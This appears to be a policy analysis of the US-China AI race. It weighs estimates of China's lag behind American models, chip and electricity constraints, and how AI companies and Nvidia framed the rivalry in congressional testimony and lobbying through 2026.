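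Security officials under Trump have pushed for measures that some American businesses dislike. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models. Many of those companies were using the models because they were cheap and nearly as good as American ones. Officials did not all agree, though. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

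### How close China is

China's models are clearly behind but close enough to worry about, and the size of the gap depends on how one measures it. The figures from 2026 are in either months or percentages, and people tend to quote whichever suits them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the Chinese model, released on June 16, was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. In cyber skills the lag was closer to four months. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four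 to fourteen. By its measure, every model at the frontier in that time has been American.

The percentages make China look much closer. Stanford's AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" and put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at a record-low 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

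Part of the difference comes from the tests. When a benchmark gets easy, every good model scores near the top and the percentage gap shrinks, regardless of how the models compare on harder work. CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 show how large this effect can be. On a set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a public software benchmark, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Developers can't train on a test they have never seen, so PortBench is probably the better guide to what the models can do on unfamiliar work, though it is only one test and has a fairly wide margin of error.

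Measuring the lag in months is also imprecise. New models improve in jumps, so analysts must either match a Chinese model with the American one just above or just below it, or fit curves through both series. The blogger scaling01 prefers the curves in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, because matching overstates or understates the lag.

Positions also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Sacks, quoted there, called the gap "narrow and fragile". British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the newest models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most recent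 estimate, from late November, is less favourable to China than the summer's headlines. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggests a lag of up to nine months and points to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip systems, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Together, these estimates make six to eight months a reasonable figure for the American lead in the second half of 2026. That lead is small, and it isn't over a single company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens in China, so stopping any one Chinese company would not achieve much.

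### Money, chips and electricity

America's advantage is much larger in spending than in model quality. In his April testimony to the Select Committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) compared the $53 billion Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Chan told the committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI.

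China is trying to end its reliance on American chips. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned 500,000. Manufacturing is the bottleneck because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. They instead run older machines over the same layer several times, which produces more defective chips and raises the cost of each working one.

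In Chan's view, the controls slowed China by making large amounts of compute hard to get, but they also pushed Beijing into a national effort to build a supply chain that American rules can't reach. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, gave an example on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He said a Chinese food delivery company had trained a near-frontier model entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. One model doesn't prove that China can do this routinely, but a committee that relies on denying China chips has to take it seriously.

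China is ahead in electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, while American companies complained that they could not get enough power for new data centres.

### Which race China is running

China's stated plans are better evidence that it is a rival than that it is racing to AGI. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that AGI is not their goal. He said that China was running "several different AI races". One is over efficiency. Chinese labs have less compute, so they try to get more from each chip by designing models that use only part of the network for each word or store numbers less precisely. Another is over adoption. Most top American models are closed and paid, while Chinese labs give theirs away, and Chinese models have overtaken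 American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A third is over robots and other machines, where China's manufacturers give it an advantage. One Chinese company, Unitree, said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in a year. Beijing also wants self-sufficiency in chips, and its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around the controls.

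The "AI Plus" initiative, which Chan cites as a main statement of this policy, aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy. Graylin says it sets adoption targets of 70% and later 90%. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, interprets the plan similarly and points out that it does not mention AGI. That omission is limited evidence of the government's aims, because a state may prefer not to advertise its most ambitious programme, and Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. But budgets and five-year plans are hard to fake for long, and China's focus on factories, robots and chips.

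Observers disagree about how much of this Beijing directs. Moolenaar and Garbarino called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, backed by state policy and capital. *Two Loops*, Luong's 2026 paper for the U.S.-China Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models improves them and attracts more users. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the openness grew out of commercial competition, because Alibaba wanted cloud customers and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. On the podcast he said that officials first scolded DeepSeek's founder for giving away such a good model and only later decided they liked the result. If he is right, the policy is deliberate now but was not at the start, and both sides are partly correct.

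Chan's testimony is also good evidence that Congress wants to hear about a race. The committee's title for the hearing was about theft, but Chan said that distillation campaigns, though serious, did not fully explain China's progress. He asked Congress for faster power-grid approvals, incentives for open American models, and computing for university researchers, and he urged the two countries to consider common safety protocols. Although he had just told the committee that China was running several races, he adopted its terms and put his proposals under the heading "How America Can Win in AI". At the same hearing Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called compute the "single most important input to winning", a claim that supports denying chips to China, which Anthropic and many security specialists also want.

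### Competition without a finishing line

All the evidence above supports the claim that the United States and China are competing in AI. It gives much weaker support to the claim that they are in a race with a finish line, after which the winner stays ahead. Members and witnesses often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second, which people rely on when they ask for an urgent exemption or subsidy.

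Graylin accepts that the competition is real but, like Arbel and Tokson, sees no finish line. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and he expects any lead in software to be shorter. He distinguishes a simple race to reach a benchmark first from an arms race, which runs on secrecy and denial. He thinks AI looks more like an innovation race, with many rounds and many winners, or a platform race, won by whoever's tools developers adopt. Like Arbel and Tokson's, his argument would weaken if an AI system could improve itself fast enough for its lead to compound. His long career in cross-border business also gives him, like a chip maker, reasons to prefer open trade.

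The White House has also struggled to say where the race ends. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) notes that people who talk about the race rarely say where the finish line is. At an Axios event, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan defined winning as most of the world using American chips, models and applications. This describes the diffusion race, so it doesn't set a finish line. Other speakers at the event wanted to protect America's lead in chips by selling China fewer of them. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that the speakers agreed America must win but disagreed about everything beyond that.

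A claim about China can be true and still not support a policy. A member might argue that a state law requiring safety reports will make America lose the race. Even if China is seven months behind, the member still has to show that writing the reports would use up a meaningful part of that lead, and that leading by, say, six months instead of seven would change anything that matters. The quality of DeepSeek's models doesn't establish either point. A tax credit or a chip ban needs the same kind of argument, though the ban at least acts directly on the gap.

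Witnesses can choose the estimate that supports their recommendation. One who wants subsidies can cite Stanford's 2.7%, one who wants to keep the export controls can cite CAISI's eight months, and both will have quoted a reputable source accurately. The House Select Committee on China has done something similar. In one report it described China's "lagging model capabilities" and argued that tighter chokepoints would prevent China from gaining durable leadership. In the November report with Homeland Security, which warned American companies off Chinese models, the chairmen stressed "near-frontier performance". Neither statement is false, because a model can be near the frontier and still several months behind it, but each report emphasized the description that supported its recommendations.

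Witnesses who warn that regulation would give China the lead seldom mention that China regulates AI too. Graylin says the Chinese internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and that developers are liable for harm their systems cause. He argues that America could therefore regulate without losing ground. But his account is selective too. The Chinese regulator's checks partly cover political messaging, which does not necessarily make a model safer in other ways. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused a task that involved building a working software exploit.

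Not all lawmakers who want to win the race conclude that AI should be deregulated. In May 2026, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, cited the rivalry to argue against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the administration that AI policy has a "dual mandate" of winning the race and managing security problems along the way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that same week that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol on AI safety, which he said was possible only because America was ahead.

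## Model and cloud companies: win by building faster with fewer rules

Companies that build AI models and the data centres behind them tend to tell Congress that America will win by building faster, and that Congress can help with quicker permits, more electricity and light federal rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft made this case to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025.

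The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had largely framed the answer before the hearing. His office promised to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation in the Senate Commerce Committee's notice, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). It chose the witnesses to represent infrastructure, hardware and software, so all four came from firms with something to build or sell, and nobody was there to argue for keeping a particular barrier.

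Some of the talk about China came from the committee. In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), neither Altman's nor Su's prepared statement names China. Altman wrote that American-led AI should prevail over "an authoritarian one", and Su wrote of "a global race". OpenAI had invoked China in every proposal it sent the White House two months earlier, but at the hearing Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and later asked each witness which country was winning. Smith and Intrator did name China in their prepared statements. Smith began by remarking that the hearing notice "aptly refers to an 'AI race,'" so he, at least, took the phrase from the committee.

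When Cruz asked how close China was, Altman said that American models were the best but the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Smith expected the race to stay close. Cruz also asked how much DeepSeek mattered. Altman called it "not a huge deal", while Intrator said it had been "a starting gun" that woke the public up to a formidable competitor. Either answer could still be right, but Altman's company competes with DeepSeek's app and had reason to play it down, while Intrator's rents out computing power and gains when people are alarmed.

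### What each company wanted

OpenAI described a race to AGI that would require an enormous amount of construction. Altman wrote that he was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. He based his case for building on a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times.

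Altman argued that continued spending made sense because the value of intelligence grows even faster than the cost of buying it, growth he called "super-exponential". He gave no figures for this. He did give one for falling prices, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every year and that cheaper AI gets used much more. He concluded, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it."

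Altman asked for permits for power plants and data centres, more chip and server production at home, entry for skilled researchers, legal certainty about training data, and a light federal framework. OpenAI had a large commercial stake in these policies. In January, Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, and he visited its first site in Abilene, Texas, the day before he testified. OpenAI told Senator Brian Schatz in writing that it was not yet profitable. It was also offering to help foreign governments with their own data centres if they invested in Stargate, so spreading American AI abroad was partly a way to finance construction at home.

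Altman also had a personal stake in one of the energy requests. He was a major investor in the fusion company Helion and chaired its board. He told senators he hoped the medium-term answer would be advanced nuclear fission and fusion, and OpenAI later wrote to the committee that government support for fusion research and pilot plants "can be crucial". In his opening remarks, Altman mentioned working with Helion but not his investment in it.

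Microsoft's Smith described the race as a contest over adoption. He argued that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity were those that used them most widely, not always those that invented them. He applied this to foreign sales as well. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 18% in China, so he thought the decisive question was whose technology the other 78% would use. He expected the first supplier to arrive to be hard to displace, as Huawei had been in telephone networks.

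From this he derived a long list of requests:

- A lead agency and firm deadlines for federal permits
- Money to train electricians, of whom he thought the country would need half a million more within a decade
- More federal funding for basic research
- Government data opened up for AI training
- Wider use of AI by government agencies
- An end to numerical caps on chip exports to countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates

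Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on AI infrastructure, over half of it in the United States, and building in more than forty countries. Nearly every item would either lower the cost of that construction or bring in customers for it. The research money would have benefited the company least directly because it goes mostly to universities, though Microsoft hires their graduates and uses their results.

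Smith was also the most specific of the four about what slowed construction. He said that Microsoft typically got its state and local permits in six to nine months, but that the federal wetlands permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers administers, often took 18 to 24 months. Congress can check that claim and could fix the problem without rewriting environmental law. Smith did not say how much of the time was spent in queues and how much on work that protects wetlands, and the right fix depends on the answer.

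Su's first recommendation was to "keep running faster", and the rest of her list matched AMD's market position quite closely. She asked for "open ecosystems", in which chips and software from different suppliers work together. AMD was challenging Nvidia, which dominated the market for AI chips, and common standards would make it easier for Nvidia's customers to switch. When Senator Gary Peters contrasted AMD's open approach with Nvidia's closed one, Su replied that openness lets innovation come from many parties. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on competition with China.

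AMD, which designs chips and pays other companies to make them, went further in its written answers after the hearing. It asked for tax incentives and refundable research credits for chip design, which it thought earlier legislation might have neglected in favour of factories. It also wanted American technology to spread abroad, where it stood to lose sales. According to Brown (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, AMD expected the chip restrictions the administration had announced in April to cost it $1.5 billion in revenue. Its 2024 accounts show total revenue of $25.8 billion.

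Su testified for AMD that the outcome of the race would shape national security for decades. But when Schatz then asked the company to name the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI, it replied that it was "not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats". AMD's caution is understandable because it sells to China, but its answer doesn't help Congress much in deciding how urgent the threat is.

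CoreWeave was the youngest of the four companies, and Intrator equated its interests with the country's more openly than anyone else, calling the company "the engine that will propel the U.S. forward in the AI race". The firm started out mining cryptocurrency with graphics chips. By the time of the hearing, it had 32 data centres, more than 250,000 AI chips and 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion, and it had gone public six weeks earlier.

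Intrator wanted stable and uniform rules, faster permits, plentiful power and narrowly drawn export controls. These priorities fit his company's position. By his own figures, CoreWeave was using about 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024 and had contracts for 1,300, so most of the capacity it had arranged was not yet running or earning anything. "Every month of delay represents lost ground", he wrote. Yet when Senator Maria Cantwell asked afterwards, in a set of questions about tariffs, whether the company expected delays in building AI infrastructure, it answered no. It explained that it already planned around long waits for transformers and switchgear, shortages of skilled workers, and overstretched local permit offices, only the last of which is a permitting problem.

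CoreWeave also explained why university researchers struggle to get compute. It prefers large, long contracts because they reduce its financial risk, so small customers wait. It suggested that the government pool demand from universities and national laboratories, which would help researchers and also create another of the large customers CoreWeave prefers.

### Four witnesses who did business together

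The four agreed on most things, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were one another's suppliers, customers and investors. Smith brought a chart of the AI industry's layers and told senators that Microsoft worked with the other three companies.

Microsoft reported in SEC filings that its funding commitments to OpenAI totaled $13 billion. Its Copilot assistants ran mainly on OpenAI's models, and a joint board of the two firms decided whether a model was safe to release. Microsoft was also CoreWeave's biggest customer, providing 62% of its 2024 revenue, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's share sale. OpenAI had signed a deal worth nearly $12 billion for CoreWeave's compute, which would also give it $350 million of CoreWeave stock. Su said that AMD had "deep partnerships" with both Microsoft and OpenAI. Five months after the hearing, OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts'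 worth of AMD's chips and received the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD.

A permit that let CoreWeave open a data centre sooner would also give OpenAI more compute, and success at OpenAI would raise the value of Microsoft's investment. When Su endorsed Altman's view of prior approval or Intrator endorsed Su's view of exports, senators were hearing from businesses that stood to gain from each other's success. But Microsoft also competes with CoreWeave in renting out compute, and Intrator argued in his statement that general-purpose clouds were the wrong design for AI. These rivalries barely came up, because the hearing was about what the industry needed from Washington.

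### Altman and the licence

Altman had last testified in May 2023, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". He proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the safety standards.

Two years later Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe with a "heavy handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous", Altman said. Smith, who had also supported licences for the most capable models in 2023, agreed that the country had to be very careful about requiring prior approval, because it would slow innovation.

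The two positions could be compatible, since the 2023 licence was for the few most powerful models and Cruz was asking about a broad European system, but Altman did not draw that distinction when he had the chance. He said that AI needs compute, algorithms and data, and that America would fall behind if rules cut off any of them. These are arguments about power plants, chip factories and copyright, and they have little to do with testing models before release. His better argument, which at least identified a drawback of prior approval, came later, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said that the European Union's long process meant OpenAI had to launch new features without it, leaving users there some months behind.

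He still supported some oversight. He told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and told John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. But he no longer called for a licence, the one element that would have allowed the government to stop a company. OpenAI later described its work with the government's AI Safety Institute as a good model of "voluntary partnership".

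Altman told Schatz that he had changed his mind, and had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He named no event that had taught him this, but the timing gives his explanation some support. OpenAI publicly opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, so at least part of the move away from binding rules came before the election that gave Republicans control of the Senate.

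The audience had changed. Fortune (2025) described "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers", and The Hill's *Lawmakers push tech leaders on AI, energy in race with China* (2025) reported a "new tone from Congress", with Republicans putting innovation ahead of regulation. Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style approval either. A witness who wants to be agreeable will offer licences to a panel that is looking for rules and warn against them when the chairman calls them a path to defeat. Smith's move in the same direction supports this explanation, since two executives are less likely to have had separate changes of heart. However, Altman did not bring the licence back for Schatz, who would have been a more sympathetic listener than Cruz, so the audience probably affected his tone more than his position.

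The third explanation is that OpenAI's business changed. In May 2023 ChatGPT was six months old. By May 2025 it had more than 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI planned to release several AI agents that year while raising money for Stargate. Critics in 2023 suspected that licences would help OpenAI by burdening smaller rivals more. By 2025 the company faced Google, Anthropic and free Chinese models, and a licence was more likely to delay its own releases than to keep those rivals out. Altman acknowledged his own interest when he argued that America had to win with products as well as models, saying he was "talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

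The business explanation best fits the direction of the change, but nothing in the hearing proves it, and the other two explanations could also be true. A person who spends two years running a fast-growing company may sincerely adopt views that suit the company. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing "a notable shift in posture" for some of the industry's leaders, and the public record contains little more about their motives.

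### Electricity, before and after

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already held a hearing on power, "Converting Energy into Intelligence", on April 9, 2025. Its witnesses included Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang (then running Scale AI) and an executive from the memory-chip maker Micron. Schmidt told members that data centres would need tens of gigawatts more power by 2030 and that it should come from every available source. David Turk, a deputy energy secretary under Biden and the only witness without a product to sell, also wanted more generation but argued for keeping federal support for clean power.

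Republicans and Democrats could therefore agree that AI needed electricity while disagreeing about how to generate it. The same dispute came up at the Senate hearing, where Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained that 90% of the previous year's new generating capacity had been wind and solar. He pressed the witnesses to say that this made the country less competitive. Smith would only say that the country needed a variety of sources. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, used a similar figure to argue for keeping the incentives behind wind and solar. Appealing to the race can't settle the dispute, since a gas plant and a solar farm with batteries could both power a data centre.

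A year later, the industry was asking for specific bills. In June 2026 Flynn represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Intel. He asked Congress to pass three bills on the grid and efficient cooling, comprehensive permitting reform, and an extension of a tax credit for chip factories that would expire at the end of the year. He also wanted a law to make the administration's AI export programme permanent.

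His main evidence on electricity was that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, more than a third of the American grid. In a footnote, he cited a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House science office the previous October. The number may well be right, and Chan's figure for 2025 was higher, but because it came from OpenAI, the trade association's testimony gave senators no independent confirmation of OpenAI's claim.

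Flynn supported some government involvement. He wanted Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing office, a legal basis and more money, and he supported a 90% budget increase for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. Both requests have a business reason as well as a public one. A testing office that cannot block a release puts little burden on his members, and a bureau with more staff issues licences faster. On the controls themselves, Flynn opposed the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track the AI chips they export, because foreign customers might see it as a sign of American government control. But for chipmaking machines he asked Washington to press its allies into stricter rules, pointing out that foreign competitors could sell equipment to China that his own members could not. He argued that this would make the controls work better, which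 is probably true, but it would also take sales away from his members' competitors.

### Would the requests survive without China?

The strongest argument for the companies is that the public needs better infrastructure anyway and AI has only made that need urgent. Smith said the technology industry would account for only about 15% of the additional electricity the country would need, with the rest going to factories, vehicles and other uses. Much of the grid is 50 years old. Electricians who learn their trade on data centres can later wire houses, and faster permits for power lines help everyone the lines serve. On this argument, the companies are asking Congress to repair infrastructure it has neglected, and were the first customers to notice the problem.

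The difficulty is who pays for the electricity data centres need. Intrator cited an Energy Department estimate that they used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Even when their national share is modest, their local share can be very large. Microsoft's new site in south-eastern Wisconsin became the state's largest industrial user of electricity. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, cited a Washington Post report that data centres could raise household bills by as much as 20%.

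Smith had the best reply of the four. He said that Microsoft adds as much electricity to the grid as it uses and asks regulators to charge it more where the grid needs upgrading, as it had done in Wisconsin. CoreWeave could point to surcharges at one or more of its planned sites, and OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to work with utilities so that costs don't fall unfairly on residents. None of the four asked Congress to make these promises binding. If infrastructure is a public need that the public should help build faster, the same bill should set a rule for who pays for it.

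Smith's written statement shows roughly which of his requests depend on the rivalry with China. His sections on permits, the grid, electricians, AI training for workers and government use of AI do not mention China. He justified those requests by ageing equipment, labour shortages and productivity, and the same evidence would apply if China had no AI industry. The sections on research and public data use China as a comparison to support requests that already had other justifications. His section on exports depends almost entirely on China. He argued that Poland or India should be allowed to buy more American chips because they might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft would want the sales anyway, but that alone would not be a reason for Congress to relax a security rule.

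OpenAI dropped China from its copyright argument when a senator pressed the company. After the hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, quoted OpenAI's warning that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to data, and asked whether America should treat intellectual property more as China does. OpenAI relied in its reply on fair use, the doctrine that allows some unlicensed use of protected work, and said the existing balance had served the country well. If that is the company's legal position, the courts can judge it without deciding who is ahead in AI.

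The opposition to prior approval is harder to classify because some of the arguments are domestic. A slow or incompetent regulator would hold back useful products whatever China did, and Intrator's worry about investing in a data centre that a later rule makes unusable doesn't depend on a foreign rival either. But those are arguments for a quick and predictable regulator. To call prior approval "disastrous", Altman needed a competitor close enough to overtake American companies while they waited, so he needed to show how long approval would take. The only delay he described was Europe's, which he put at "some number of months".

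## Chip sellers: win by selling abroad

Nvidia sells most of the chips that model and cloud companies put in their data centres. It agrees with those companies that America must win, but its version of winning depends on customers abroad, and for years those have included customers in China. AMD, its smaller American rival, has similar interests. Both companies argue for the diffusion race.

### The argument, step by step

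Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the argument many times, and it goes roughly like this:

1. AI developers write software for particular chips. Most of them use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving the work to another company's chips takes time and money.
2. China has a very large number of AI developers. If they work on American chips, the models and tools they publish will run best on American chips, which gives people elsewhere a reason to buy them.
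3. If Washington bans the sales, Chinese developers turn to Huawei. Huawei then has a home market with no American competitor, money to improve its chips, and many engineers fixing its software.
4. Huawei sells the improved chips abroad, as it did with 5G telephone equipment, and other countries build their AI on a Chinese standard.
5. America should therefore keep the newest chips for itself and sell China somewhat older ones.

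The evidence is strongest for the third step, because Chinese suppliers have taken a large part of the market from Nvidia since 2023, as Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee. But Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry well before the American controls. If China intends to replace Nvidia anyway, sales now would give Chinese labs better chips without keeping the market for America.

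The fourth step is weaker because manufacturing limits how many good chips Huawei can get, and a company short of chips at home has few to export. Nvidia's sales in China could even free some of Huawei's output for customers abroad.

Any benefit from keeping Chinese developers on American software would take years to appear, but a Chinese lab can use a new chip the week it arrives. Someone who expects AGI soon will therefore care much more about the immediate help the chips give Chinese labs.

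### From testimony to private meetings

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made an early version of the argument in September 2023 to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that was considering rules for AI. He wrote in his prepared statement that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. American chips might be the most efficient and easiest to use, he said, but developers abroad had alternatives, and other countries would build AI with or without American parts. His main argument was that export restrictions would fail, but the Commerce Department tightened them a month later.

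Huang said in a November 2025 interview with the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", according to written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee by Pottinger (2026), a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Huang soon revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger replied that China's leaders and developers were much less confident, because they could neither buy enough advanced chips nor make them at scale.

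The claim that China has nearly caught up helps a company that wants to sell chips there, because it makes the chips seem less important to the outcome of the race. It also weakens the rest of Nvidia's case, because if Huawei's chips are almost as good, Chinese developers have less reason to stay with Nvidia when they are allowed to choose.

On December 3, 2025, Huang met privately with Trump and, separately, with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). The subjects included limited chip sales to China. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters that if he wanted objective advice on selling technology to China, Huang was "not it" (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Huang would rather lobby Republicans in secret than explain himself in public.

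Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it had been allowed to sell there since the controls began. The timing suggests that the meeting helped, but it is unclear how much, because advisers such as David Sacks already favoured selling.

Lawmakers from both parties objected, also appealing to the race. At the January 2026 hearing where Pottinger testified, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration was "ceding our advantage", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in a letter the committee published that the sales risked undercutting the advantage Trump had won in his first term. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass,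 blamed "business executives who promote China as a partner" in testimony that the think tank posted. He singled out Huang for saying "China Hawk" should be a "badge of shame".

In June 2026 Warren asked Huang to answer such criticism in public. Her invitation (Warren (2026)) offered him five minutes to speak about export controls and Nvidia's business in China, followed by questions, at a Senate Banking hearing on June 11. Domino Theory quotes his reply, "I am unable to attend", in a letter that invited her to tour Nvidia's headquarters instead. Warren did not chair the committee and could not compel him to come. She said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* that he had dinner with Republican senators soon afterwards.

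The committee still heard Nvidia's position that month when Flynn testified against chip tracking, because he represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs. Huang sits on Trump's science and technology advisory council and went with the president to Beijing in May, according to crypto.news. Congressional testimony alone therefore understates how often the company makes its case in Washington.

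### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's annual reports give its revenue from China, including Hong Kong and including products such as gaming chips. Its fiscal years end in January.

| Fiscal year | China revenue | Share of total | Main change in US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | No country-wide limit on AI chips |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | October 2022: licences for the A100 and H100 |
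| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | October 2023: limits extended to the slower A800 and H800 |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | Nvidia sells the H20, designed to fit the limits |

Nvidia's revenue from China roughly tripled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, despite controls meant to keep advanced chips out. The company designed a weaker chip for China each time the rules changed, while demand for AI chips grew everywhere. The rules did hurt Nvidia in the short term. China's share of its data-centre revenue fell from between a fifth and a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter after the October 2023 rule.

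The largest direct loss came in April 2025, when the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in H20 inventory and purchase commitments. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. Its total revenue from China fell from $5.5 billion that quarter to $2.8 billion in the next. Huang told investors in May that a $50 billion Chinese market was now effectively closed to American industry.

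These are large sums, but Nvidia was doing well without China. Its total revenue was about $44 billion in the quarter of the write-off and still growing fast. It had more to lose in the longer term if Huawei became a strong competitor, which is the outcome it warns Congress about. Preventing that could also be in the national interest, but Nvidia would have reason to give the warning even if it weren't.

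AMD also expected to lose sales under the April 2025 restrictions, though on a much smaller scale.

Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. The Commerce Department's rule of January 13, 2026 replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. A seller must show that American buyers have enough supply, and it may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sells in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must have security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes. The government collects its share through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way elsewhere, according to The Star.

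Because the government takes a quarter of each sale, it also has a financial reason, unrelated to security, to approve more licences.

### The hearing of December 3, 2026

Exactly a year after the closed meetings, Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. By then, evidence of illegal sales had complicated the argument over legal ones. Reports had described advanced Nvidia chips reaching Chinese companies through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and attention had settled on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of them. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former head, which gave them reason to doubt that Nvidia had scrutinised the company as closely as its other buyers.

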